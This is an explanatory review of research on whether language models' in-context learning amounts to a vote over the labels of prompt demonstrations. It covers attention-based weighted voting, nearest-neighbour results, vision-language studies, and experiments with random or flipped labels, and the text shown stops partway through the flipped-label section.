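# Is in-context learning a majority vote over the examples? How transformers use their prompt to predict

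## What is in-context learning, and what would count as a vote?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay unchanged. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts to improve these predictions. For most of the history of machine learning, a model needed more training to do a new task. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that their model GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt.

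A prompt of this kind, for judging whether a remark about a film is favourable, might look like this:

```
The plot dragged for two hours -> negative
I laughed from start to finish -> positive
Dull songs and a tired cast -> negative
A warm and funny comedy -> positive
The seats cost far too much -> negative
The jokes had the whole room laughing ->
```

Each of the first five lines is a demonstration, which pairs an input with its answer, called the label. The last line is the query, which a capable model continues with "positive". The model's zero-shot answer is the one it gives when the prompt contains only the query.

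In symbols, the demonstrations are pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, the query is $x$, and the weights are $\theta$. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives the prediction as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} P_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x),$$

that is, the label to which the model gives the highest probability after the whole prompt. Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is a fixed list of permitted labels. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) the maximum runs over the model's entire vocabulary instead. The difference matters for what follows, since a model that may choose only between "positive" and "negative" has no chance to give an answer from outside the prompt.

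*Nested Learning* (2025) points out that Brown and colleagues' definition of in-context learning also covered tasks that the prompt describes in plain language, and that later theoretical work narrowed it. The dispute about voting concerns the narrower definition, because an instruction has no labels to count.

The model may only be counting labels, learning nothing about film remarks from the prompt and returning whichever label appears there most often. Baldassini and colleagues tested this possibility in 2024 on models that take images as well as text. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "vote" means, and the natural place to look for a vote inside the model is its attention mechanism.

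### How attention can add up labels

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token of the prompt and revises these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position a head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (The query vector is a technical object at every position, and has only its name in common with the query at the end of the prompt.) The head then does the following for the current position:

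1. It takes the dot product of the current query vector with the key vector at each position $i$ and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of those vectors. The result is a score $s_i$, high where query and key match.
2. It turns the scores into weights by the softmax function, $w_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The weights are positive and sum to one, and raising a score by one multiplies that position's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7.
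3. It outputs the weighted average of the value vectors, $\sum_i w_i v_i$.

*Supervised learning pays attention* (Craig and Tibshirani, 2025) illustrates the mechanism with a sentence in which Harvey plays with Jonny before "he" goes home. A head that resolves the pronoun gives "Harvey" a large weight at the position of "he", and the vector for "he" takes on information about Harvey.

Now let the value vectors be labels, with "negative" written as (1, 0) and "positive" as (0, 1), and let the head attend from the end of the prompt to the five demonstrations. The first entry of its output is then the total weight on negative demonstrations, and the second is the total weight on positive ones. This is a weighted vote in which demonstration $i$ has a vote of size $w_i$. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) analyse a one-layer network of this type in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest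 Neighbor In Context*. They code the labels as +1 and −1, so the sign of a single output number gives the winner. In their formula the softmax also includes the query, with a label of zero, so any weight on the query counts for neither label.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that attention's weighted sum has the same form as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a statistical method from 1964 that predicts an unknown quantity by averaging known cases, each weighted by its similarity to the new one. The function that measures similarity is called a kernel, and in attention it is $\exp(q \cdot k / \sqrt{d})$. Craig and Tibshirani point out that the classical estimator treats similarity as closeness in space, whereas a transformer learns during training which kinds of similarity are useful.

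There is some evidence that a trained language model puts labels where the algebra requires them, though none of this proves it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models with three to four billion parameters each on prompts like the one above, but with the made-up labels "foo" and "bar". They found the identity of each label on the value side of attention and the class of the sentence before it on the key side.

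### Three voting rules

The crudest rule is the plain majority vote, which returns the most frequent label:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{R} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i = R].$$

The bracket equals one when demonstration $i$ has label $R$ and zero otherwise. The formula does not include the query, so for a given set of demonstrations this rule returns the same label for every query.

Nearest-neighbour prediction lets only the $k$ demonstrations most similar to the query vote. With $N_k(x)$ for that group, the rule, which Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, state in equivalent form, is

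$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{R} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = R].$$

The similarity-weighted vote admits everybody but gives closer demonstrations a larger ballot:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{R} \sum_{i:\, y_i = R} \exp\big(s(x, x_i)\big),$$

where $s(x, x_i)$ is the similarity between the query and demonstration $i$. This is the attention tally, since dividing every total by the same softmax denominator leaves the winner unchanged. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, call it weighted voting as well.

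Suppose that the five film remarks have these similarities to the query about the jokes:

| Demonstration | Label | Similarity $s$ | Ballot $e^s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I laughed from start to finish | positive | 2.0 | 7.39 |
| A warm and funny comedy | positive | 1.5 | 4.48 |
| The plot dragged for two hours | negative | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| Dull songs and a tired cast | negative | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| The seats cost far too much | negative | 0.1 | 1.11 |

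The plain vote goes to "negative", three to two. The weighted vote goes to "positive", 11.87 to 3.98, or about 75% of the total. Nearest-neighbour prediction gives "positive" for $k = 1$ and $k = 3$, and "negative" for $k = 5$, where it is the same as the plain vote.

Multiplying every similarity by a constant $\beta$ before taking the exponential connects these rules. At $\beta = 0$ all demonstrations have equal weight, which gives the plain vote. When $\beta$ is large enough, the closest demonstration outweighs all the others combined. In the example, the predicted label changes at a $\beta$ of roughly 0.27. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent can train their one-layer network towards large $\beta$, where it copies the label of the single nearest neighbour. For odd $k$ from three up to two fewer than the number of demonstrations, Wu and Cao proved that no network of this one-layer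 type can reproduce $k$-nearest-neighbour prediction on every input in one step. Softmax weights fall off gradually with the score, while $k$-nearest-neighbour prediction gives equal weight to the $k$ nearest demonstrations and none to the rest. The same layer can reproduce it by running repeatedly, selecting one neighbour at a time and masking it before the next step. The impossibility proof does not extend to deep models, which have many layers.

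Two complications affect nearly every experiment on the subject. The first is how the demonstrations are chosen. Many systems use retrieval, which searches a large store of labelled examples and fills the prompt with those most similar to the query. A majority vote over such a prompt is nearest-neighbour prediction over the store, so it is a much better classifier than its simplicity suggests.

The other complication is that the similarity function can determine the answer by itself. If $s$ may be any function, a weighted vote can return any label in the prompt by rating the demonstrations with that label as close. Han and colleagues found that the heads whose weights best predicted the model's answers tended to favour demonstrations that were "prediction-similar", meaning that the model, given each text alone, expected similar words to follow. A measure like that may already contain a judgement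 of sentiment, in which case the vote would add little. For the voting claim to be meaningful, someone must either fix the similarity in advance, for instance with a separate program that compares sentences, or take it from the model's own attention.

### Matching the answers or matching the computation

The claim that in-context learning is a vote may be about the model's behaviour or its mechanism. The behavioural claim is that the model gives the same answer as a voting rule on each query, which we can test by running both on the same prompts. The mechanistic claim is that the model computes its answer by tallying labels, and testing this requires examining its internal computation.

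A model may give the same answers as a majority vote on ordinary prompts while computing something else. When demonstrations from one class cluster around the query, for example, almost any sensible classifier picks that class. A head may also compute an accurate tally that later layers override. Han and colleagues' best-known measurement compares such tallies with the model's answers. For each of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they computed the label that would win if the head's attention weights were counted as votes. On a sentiment task, the best head's winning label matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time. That is striking, but this head was the best of 448 candidates, and a match does not show that the model relies on the head. Interventions are stronger evidence. Gao and Gao swap internal activations between two nearly identical prompts and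 measure how much the answer changes.

Even the behavioural reading requires more than equal accuracy, which is what papers most often report. Two predictors that are each right on 80% of two-class queries agree everywhere if they err on the same queries, disagree on 32% of queries if their errors are statistically independent, and disagree on 40% if their errors never coincide. Disagreement can reach the sum of the two error rates, so similar accuracies are good evidence of agreement when both are near 100%, but almost no evidence when both are low.

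*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compares language models with a nearest-neighbour vote over the same retrieved demonstrations, on six text-classification datasets. It measures the accuracy of each and the agreement between them, using Cohen's kappa. A kappa of one means identical answers, and zero means no more agreement than the two predictors' label frequencies would produce by chance. The results below are for three of the datasets, with 20 demonstrations and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

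| Dataset | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive language) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| AuTexTification (machine-written text) | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

The vote is about as accurate as the model on all three. Kappa shows that the two tend to give the same answers on news topics, but on machine-written text they agree no more often than chance would predict, even though they are wrong equally often.

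The same caution applies to a comparison in *TaskVICL* (2026), a paper on choosing demonstrations for models that take in images. On questions about the object in a picture, a majority vote over four retrieved examples scored 93.15% and the model itself scored 94.54%. On questions about the setting, the vote scored 62.59% and the model 63.70%. Although the gap is about one point both times, the object scores imply that the vote and the model agree on at least 87% of queries, while the setting scores would allow them to differ on more than 70%.

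### What no vote can do

A vote in the strict sense, whatever similarity measure it uses, can only return a label that appears in the demonstrations, and it gives a label no weight beyond what the demonstrations contribute.

Translation shows the first limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a prompt that pairs the sea with "la mer", oysters with "huitre" and the window with "la fenetre", and then leaves cheese to be translated. The right continuation is "fromage", and no weighting of the prompt's three French answers can produce it. A similar test for classification leaves the correct label out of every demonstration. According to *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025), accuracy then drops sharply but not to zero. It would fall to zero if the model could only copy from the prompt.

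The second limit is that a vote can use some knowledge from training through its similarity function, but none through the labels. It treats "positive" and "negative" as arbitrary tokens, so swapping them throughout the prompt must swap the answer. A language model was trained on many favourable and unfavourable reviews, which gives it a basis for labelling a remark positive even without demonstrations. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, Narnoli and Surdeanu's vote over 20 retrieved demonstrations was right 73% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4o-mini. They attribute such gaps to what the model retains from training.

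So a pure vote is not a complete account of in-context learning. The demonstrations might still contribute through a vote, with prior knowledge added on top. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) builds its theory on that division, with one class of predictors that only blends the labels in the context and another that relies on the model's weights. *Contrast Matters* (2026) similarly measures in-context learning by how close a model's output comes to the similarity-weighted labels. These are reasonable working definitions, but they assume that learning from the demonstrations is a vote, which is the claim in dispute. A model that scores well on such a measure can behave like a vote, but a model that learned from its prompt in some other way would score badly.

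There are three main candidates for the other way. In the first, the transformer's layers do something equivalent to gradient descent, repeatedly correcting a small temporary model to fit the demonstrations. In the second, the model performs Bayesian inference, using the demonstrations to identify which of the many tasks from its training applies. In the third, the model condenses the demonstrations into an internal representation of the task, called a task vector, and applies it to the query.

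These accounts overlap. Han and colleagues proved, under assumptions about the training text, that Bayesian prediction comes close to a similarity-weighted average of labels as demonstrations accumulate. Yao, Jia and colleagues showed in *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) that, in a simplified linear setting, fitting parameters to the demonstrations and routing information through attention both amount to kernel ridge regression, a relative of the weighted vote in which a demonstration can also have negative weight. A formula that fits the model's answers may therefore be consistent with more than one account of how the model reached them.

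## Where does the majority-vote claim come from, and has it held up?

The majority-vote claim took its current form in research on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with labelled examples that resembled the query and concluded that the model "mostly does a majority vote" over them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used that idea as the starting point for their tests in *Mimicking or Reasoning*. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) still lists voting among the shortcuts that may explain why examples help such models.

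### The 2024 experiment

Baldassini and colleagues studied IDEFICS and OpenFlamingo, each with nine billion parameters. Both are open reproductions of Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind model that accepts prompts of alternating images and text. The team ran the voting comparison on IDEFICS, which generally scored higher and responded more to demonstrations.

The twelve datasets covered classification, image captioning and answering questions about images. The classification tasks were to name the object in a photograph (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 100 and 1,000 classes), detect hateful memes, and judge the sentiment of film-review sentences shown as images (Rendered SST-2). Each prompt contained 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations and no instruction, so the model had to work out the task from the examples. With no demonstrations, it scored 0.00% on the memes and 0.02% on the film reviews, presumably because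 nothing in the prompt indicated which words to answer with.

The demonstrations came from a retrieval method called RICES, which uses CLIP, a separate network that turns images and texts into vectors for comparison. For each query, RICES scores every training example by how similar its image is to the query's, adds the similarity of its text if there is any, keeps the highest-scoring examples and puts the closest one last.

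The voting baseline used the same retrieved examples and weighted each one's vote by $e^{S}$, where $S$ is its RICES score. The "majority vote" in this study is therefore weighted by similarity, but in practice it must have been close to a plain count, since a score gap of 0.1 makes one vote only 11% larger than another. The baseline's accuracy on the film reviews fell from 92.26% with four examples to 78.38% with 32, which would be hard to explain if the few closest examples had received most of the weight.

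These are the results with 16 demonstrations:

| Dataset | Model, random examples | Model, retrieved examples | Vote over the retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 49.68 | 75.68 | 81.24 |
| ImageNet | 23.90 | 75.18 | 79.52 |
| Hateful Memes | 52.00 | 63.40 | 62.40 |
| Rendered SST-2 | 57.62 | 82.84 | 82.96 |
| COCO (captions) | 103.66 | 106.44 | 59.00 |
| VQAv2 (questions) | 55.39 | 56.26 | 43.12 |
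| OK-VQA (questions) | 42.58 | 46.87 | 15.14 |
| VizWiz (questions) | 29.71 | 34.17 | 43.55 |

The caption scores use CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions that can exceed 100. The others are percentages.

In classification, retrieval raised the model's accuracy by up to 51 points, but the majority vote did about as well or better without any language model. Baldassini and colleagues called in-context learning with RICES "useless" for such tasks. That is fair advice for users of IDEFICS, since the vote takes far less computation.

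The near-tie in accuracy is weaker evidence about how the model works. Baldassini and colleagues compared overall accuracies, not individual answers. With scores of 82.84% and 82.96% on the film reviews, the model and the vote could still disagree on up to 34% of queries. The near-tie also falls where the two accuracy curves cross. The vote led by 92.26% to 75.80% with four examples, and the model led by 80.18% to 78.38% with 32. A model that simply took the vote would also have scored about 92% with four examples.

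The claim also applies only to retrieved examples. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so 16 random examples include the query's class only about 15% of the time. The model still classified nearly half the queries correctly, so it can't have relied on a vote alone.

To test whether the label counts mattered, Baldassini and colleagues built prompts for the memes and the film reviews with equal numbers of examples from each class, choosing the closest ones from each. With 16 examples, the model's accuracy fell from 63.40% to 58.30% on the memes and from 82.84% to 77.30% on the film reviews. The vote's accuracy also fell, and they took this as a sign that the model relies on the distribution of labels. But the model's drop seems too small for a plain vote, which could only guess when the labels are tied eight to eight, while the model still classified 77% of the film reviews correctly. With 32 examples,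 balancing did not reduce its accuracy (80.18% before, 80.34% after). Balancing also replaces close neighbours with more distant ones, which could hurt any method that learns from examples. The remaining accuracy could come from a similarity-weighted vote or from the model classifying each review by its content.

Neither kind of vote depends on the order of the examples, but the model's accuracy did. When Baldassini and colleagues put the closest example first instead of last, accuracy fell from 82.84% to 67.72% on the film reviews and by less than two points on CIFAR-100. They connected this with recency bias, a tendency to repeat the answers of the last examples. They searched 5,000 outputs for answers that exactly matched one in the prompt, excluding "yes" and "no" because these are so common. On questions about pictures, the model gave the last example's answer in 12% of cases, regardless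 of the number of examples. For captions, this fell from 24% with four examples to 4% with 32. Exact copies were extremely rare when the examples were random.

Twelve per cent is too little to explain most of the model's answers. The count also favours the end of the prompt, because when several demonstrations had the matching answer, the researchers recorded only the last. RICES also places the most similar example last, so some of the copied answers were probably correct. When the researchers reversed the order, the model copied the last demonstration's answer less often but still favoured recent demonstrations over more similar ones.

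Outside classification, majority voting mostly failed. Captions rarely repeat, so voting on them just reuses the caption of another photograph. The exception is VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people, where the vote scored nine points higher than the model.

Baldassini and colleagues then tested how much the model could gain from better answers in the prompt. In their oracle test, the retriever looked up the correct answer to the query and selected examples with similar answers, which no real system could do. Accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 56.26% to 82.97%, and the caption score rose from 106.44 to 139.03. They call this "soft copy", meaning that the model reuses answers close to the right one. On CIFAR-100, the oracle could fill the prompt with sixteen examples of the correct class, and accuracy reached 91.98%. Any vote would have scored 100%, so about 8% of the time the model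 gave a different answer from the unanimous labels, or at least one that the scoring program assigned to a different class.

### Do the demonstration images matter?

If the model weights its demonstrations by comparing their images with the query's, it should do much worse without the demonstration images. Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, removed or blanked those images and found that performance on captioning and picture questions hardly changed, even when RICES had chosen the demonstrations. Removing the query's own image cut question-answering performance by up to half and captioning performance by almost 100%. Replacing the demonstrated answers with random English words brought performance close to zero. Swapping each answer for a different answer to the same question, such as "5" for "3" when the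 question asks for a number of books, did little harm.

They trace this partly to the design of Flamingo and its reproductions. In the layers that bring images into the language model, each piece of text can attend only to the image immediately before it. The query's text therefore can't attend directly to the demonstration images, and information from them can reach it only through the demonstrations' text. But the design cannot be the full explanation, because Chen and colleagues saw similar patterns in Qwen-VL, which lacks it. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) tested seven models on captioning in *What do vision-language models see in the context?* and likewise found that attention went mainly to the text.

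Other tasks give a different result. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, tested models with up to 80 billion parameters. Removing or replacing the demonstration images made little difference on medical questions but clearly reduced accuracy on extracting information from images full of text. Baldassini and colleagues found that object classification also depended on the images when the examples were random. Pairing the labels with unrelated images cut CIFAR-100 accuracy from 49.68% to 6.65%. With retrieved examples, the same change lowered accuracy only from 75.68% to 72.07%, because the labels alone were nearly enough to identify the answer.

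### When the retriever has already classified the query

How often the correct label appears in the prompt depends on the retriever. *TaskVICL* reports how many of four retrieved bird photographs show the same species as the query. Random selection finds 0.02 on average, retrieval with a small CLIP model finds 1.86, and the best training-free retriever in the paper finds 2.89. With good retrieval, the prompt usually names the correct species, often several times. A majority vote then looks sufficient because the retriever has already done most of the task by finding similar examples.

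The clearest demonstration comes from a text-only study that predates the debate about images. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 judge IMDB film reviews after seeing three examples from SST-2. They compared GPT-3's answers with a majority vote over the same three examples. They selected the examples using RoBERTa, a network that encodes sentences as vectors, and tested both a general version and one trained further on SST-2's sentiment labels.

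| Retriever | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| General RoBERTa | 50.20% | 91.99% |
| RoBERTa trained on sentiment | 92.46% | 93.43% |

Changing the retriever raised the vote's accuracy by 42 points and GPT-3's by 1.4. The general encoder finds sentences that are alike in many ways, but their sentiment did not predict the query's. The encoder trained on sentiment places favourable reviews near other favourable reviews, so searching for neighbours is itself a way of classifying. GPT-3 must have disagreed with the vote on at least 41% of the reviews in the first row, although the second row alone might suggest that it was taking a vote. Close neighbours made little difference to GPT-3, which averaged 87.95% accuracy with random examples.

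Huang and colleagues took demonstrations from a different dataset than the query, so that a retriever was less likely to find the answer among them. They tested OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2 on general-knowledge questions about pictures, with demonstrations about reading the text in pictures. Additional demonstrations brought little or no improvement, and similar examples did worse than random ones. The researchers suspect that the earlier gains came largely from learning the expected form of an answer. In further tests with newer models, including some with 72 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.0, accuracy varied little with the number or choice of demonstrations. However, most of these tasks make sense without examples, so the results are weak evidence about models that have to learn a new category from the prompt.

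### A retest with a stronger model

In November 2026 *TaskVICL* revisited the voting comparison with Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model with four billion parameters. The test used four demonstrations and five sets of images: textures, aircraft, birds, dogs and pets. This time the baseline was a plain majority vote, with ties going to the label of the nearest example. The neighbours came from two versions of CLIP or from the paper's own retriever, which compares Qwen's internal activations for the query with its activations for the stored examples. On average over the five datasets, the results were as follows:

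| Source of the neighbours | Vote | Qwen with the same neighbours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP model | 58.77% | 75.09% | 16.32 |
| Larger CLIP model | 73.53% | 80.77% | 7.24 |
| Qwen's internal activations | 81.14% | 83.46% | 2.32 |

Qwen outperformed a majority vote over the demonstrations' labels on every dataset with every retriever. *TaskVICL* concludes that the model uses information in the demonstrations beyond their majority label, for example when their labels differ.

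Knowledge from training could also explain the gap. Without demonstrations, Qwen's accuracy on these five datasets averages 54.68%, close to the 58.77% of the weakest vote. If the errors of Qwen's unaided answer and those of the vote were independent on each dataset, at least one of the two would be right on about 79% of queries. A model that was good at choosing between them could then reach 75% without learning anything else from the demonstrations. It could use the labels to narrow 200 bird species down to three or four, then use its training knowledge of birds to pick the best fit. The averages do not show how much of the gap arises this way, but the shrinking differences fit the explanation, since a better retriever leaves fewer mistakes for prior knowledge to correct.

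Results from a second model in the same paper support this reading. The vote over CLIP's neighbours does not involve the language model, so the vote figures above also serve as a baseline for InternVL3.5-4B, which answered with the same neighbours. InternVL has much less prior knowledge of these categories, averaging 30.16% without demonstrations. With the larger CLIP model's neighbours, it scored 63.68% against 73.53% for the vote and did worse than the vote on all five datasets. With the smaller CLIP model's neighbours, it averaged slightly higher than the vote, at 61.39% against 58.77%. Whether in-context learning beats voting therefore depends on the model, and the one with more prior knowledge did better.

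The third row of the table needs care because the retriever compares Qwen's activations, so a vote over those neighbours already uses visual information that Qwen extracts from the images. On the birds, 72.20% of the neighbours belonged to the query's species, although Qwen could name only 37.18% of the birds without help. Its activations evidently distinguished many species that it could not name.

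An experiment on the same birds measured how much the labels contributed. Qwen first guessed the species in every stored photograph. The researchers then gave it the same four neighbours in the same order, once with the true labels and once with Qwen's own guesses. Accuracy was 81.50% with the true labels and 37.73% with the guesses, barely above the 37.18% it reached without demonstrations. Of the 3,640 birds Qwen had originally misnamed, it got 74.92% right with the true labels and 4.62% right with its guesses.

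Seeing similar birds therefore did not help unless the prompt also gave their correct names. Labels sometimes did harm, too. Of the 2,154 birds that Qwen had named correctly without demonstrations, it got about 7% wrong after seeing correctly labelled neighbours chosen using its own activations, and about 15% wrong when the smaller CLIP model was used to choose them. These results show that Qwen's answers depend strongly on the labels. We would expect this if Qwen were taking a vote, but also if it were learning the right names for species it could already recognise.

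### Why the two studies differ

| | Baldassini and colleagues | *TaskVICL* |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Weighted by similarity | Plain majority, with ties to the nearest |
| Demonstrations | 4 to 32 | 4 |
| Instruction and list of labels in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Form of the answer | Free text | Only listed labels allowed |
| Model | IDEFICS, from 2023 | Qwen3-VL, from 2025 |
| Classification tasks | Objects, memes, film reviews | Textures, aircraft, birds, dogs, pets |

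Neither study changed these features one at a time, so Qwen's advantage over the vote does not by itself show that models have become better at learning from examples. The way the models had to answer may matter a good deal. A vote always returns a valid label, and Qwen had to choose from a full list of labels, but IDEFICS had to produce the right words without a list. For the photographs, a program assigned IDEFICS's output to the class whose name could be reached with the fewest letter changes. For the memes and film reviews, only an exact match counted. Some of the vote's lead in 2024 may therefore have come from badly worded answers.

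The smaller number of demonstrations is an unlikely explanation, because IDEFICS did worse relative to the vote with four examples than with sixteen on all four classification datasets. The list of labels does not fully explain the result either. InternVL also had the list and still did worse than the vote over the larger CLIP model's neighbours.

Models also respond differently to demonstrations. On textures and birds, reversing or shuffling the examples changed Qwen's accuracy by less than one point, so the strong effect of order on IDEFICS is not general. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) found that Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller, older Qwen model, correctly classified 94% of images from four CIFAR categories without demonstrations, but only 38% after 64 correctly labelled ones. *Contrast Matters* reports that training can also encourage blind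 copying of labels, which is more likely in models fine-tuned on prompts whose examples all resemble the query than in models fine-tuned on prompts that mix similar and dissimilar examples.

The finding that retrieved demonstrations help classification mainly through their labels has held up under these changes of design. A vote over the retrieved examples has also remained a strong baseline, although *TaskVICL* notes that recent papers on choosing demonstrations do not report it. The general claim that in-context learning cannot beat such a vote has not held up. Neither study examined a model's internals to see whether it counts labels.

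### Comparing individual answers

Most results for individual queries come from text. In Narnoli and Surdeanu's comparison, for example, agreement with the vote varied widely between tasks.

Another approach is to put the query itself among the demonstrations, with a label attached, and see whether the model repeats that label. *Z-ICL* (2022) uses this test with both correct and incorrect labels to measure what it calls the copying effect, in which predictions lean heavily towards the label of any demonstration that closely resembles the query, even if that label is wrong. Nearest-neighbour prediction or a sharply weighted vote would produce this effect, but a vote that counts every demonstration equally would not.

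*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports a weaker effect on SST-2, averaged over several language models with ten examples in the prompt. When one example was a copy of the query, the models did not reliably repeat its label, whereas nearest-neighbour prediction always would. With four copies, they gave the right label every time, even when the labels were exchanged or made up. In a plain vote, the four copies would lose or tie in about 11% of prompts if the other six examples came at random from two equally common classes. A similarity-weighted vote fits both results if four copies outweigh the other six examples but one copy does not outweigh the other nine. A model that becomes more confident with each copy, because each is further evidence about the right answer, fits them equally well.

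## How much do the labels in the prompt decide the answer?

A voting rule takes its answer entirely from the demonstrations' labels, so changing those labels directly tests whether a language model is voting. Researchers have tried randomizing the labels, swapping them, replacing them with meaningless words, and making one label more common than the rest.

A pure vote makes definite predictions for each change. A vote combined with prior knowledge is harder to pin down, but a simple version gives each label $R$ the score

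$$\text{score}(R) = \log P_0(R \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{i:\, y_i = R} w_i.$$

Here $P_0$ is the model's zero-shot probability, the $w_i$ are voting weights that sum to one, and $\lambda$ sets how much the demonstrations count. With two labels, the margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other, measured in nats (natural-log units). The demonstrations can move it by at most $\lambda$ in either direction. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 90% without demonstrations has a margin of about 2.2 nats, so wrong labels can reverse its answer only if $\lambda$ is larger than that.

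| Change to the labels | Plain majority vote | Similarity-weighted vote | Weighted vote plus prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance accuracy | Chance accuracy | Some loss, but still above chance |
| All exchanged | Every answer reverses, apart from ties | Every answer reverses | Answers reverse only where the vote outweighs the prior |
| Replaced by "foo" and "bar" | No change | No change | The prior's contribution disappears |
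| One label more frequent | The frequent label always wins | The frequent label gains, but close neighbours can outvote it | The frequent label gains, mainly in doubtful cases |

### Random labels

The best-known test comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations at a time. The two largest models were tested on only six of the datasets. The demonstrations had either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the permitted ones. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 points in multiple choice.

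A pure vote cannot do this, because random labels contain no information about the query. The winner would be correct only as often as a guess, whatever similarity measure sets the weights. Labels that were all wrong also did limited damage. In multiple choice, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement it got from demonstrations, although it lost nearly ten points in classification.

When Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words, models that predict the label from the text scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the correct list. Replacing the demonstrated inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. When the demonstrations did not pair inputs with labels, models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. The researchers concluded that demonstrations mainly show which answers are permitted, what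 the texts are like and how to lay out the answer, while the link between text and label comes from training.

This conclusion is weaker than the averages suggest. Several of the models were close to guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so changing the labels could not lower their scores much. Results also varied widely between individual cases, and GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset.

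Yoo, Kim and colleagues pursued both points in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022). On 17 classification datasets, they varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. Most of the datasets with slopes under 0.1 were ones on which the models did poorly anyway.

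If a similarity-weighted vote is right on 80% of two-class queries with correct labels, it is right on 20% when all the labels are wrong, a drop of 60 points. The models' average drop was about half that, which suggests that they relied partly on prior knowledge. However, the average also includes tasks that the models could not do.

The largest drop, about 80 points for GPT-J on hate speech, may only reflect class imbalance. Yoo and colleagues measured plain accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues used a score that weights rare and common classes equally. If 90% of the sentences in a dataset are harmless, a majority vote over typical demonstrations gets 90% accuracy with correct labels and 10% with swapped ones, without comparing the query to the demonstrations.

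Accuracy can also hide the effect of random labels. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth repeated the random-label test and recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct label. For LLaMA-2-70B, random labels lowered the average log-probability on all nine tasks. On film reviews it fell by 0.51, which means the typical probability was about 40% lower. The correct label can lose that much probability and still be the most likely, so the answer often stays the same. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations and was stronger in larger models, which helps explain why a test with 16 demonstrations and mostly smaller models found so little effect.

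They also created a task whose answers no model could have seen in training: identifying which of two of the researchers had written a private message. All three LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing and improved with more examples. The link between style and author must have come from the labels. The models could have predicted the author by taking a vote among messages in a similar style or by learning each author's habits.

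*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested three models with one to eight billion parameters on identifying an animal from a short description as a dog, cat, bird or fish. Accuracy was 78–92% when the eight demonstrations had balanced labels and 45–73% when the labels were random. The losses are larger than in 2022, but a pure vote over random labels would have scored about 25%, so the models still get much of their accuracy from something other than the labels.

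### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Random labels cancel out on average, but flipped labels consistently favor the wrong answer. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested the effect of flipped labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using six two-class tasks with 16 demonstrations of each class. They flipped a growing share of the labels but scored the answers against the original ones, so a score well below 50% meant that the model was following the prompt rather than the ordinary meaning of the words.

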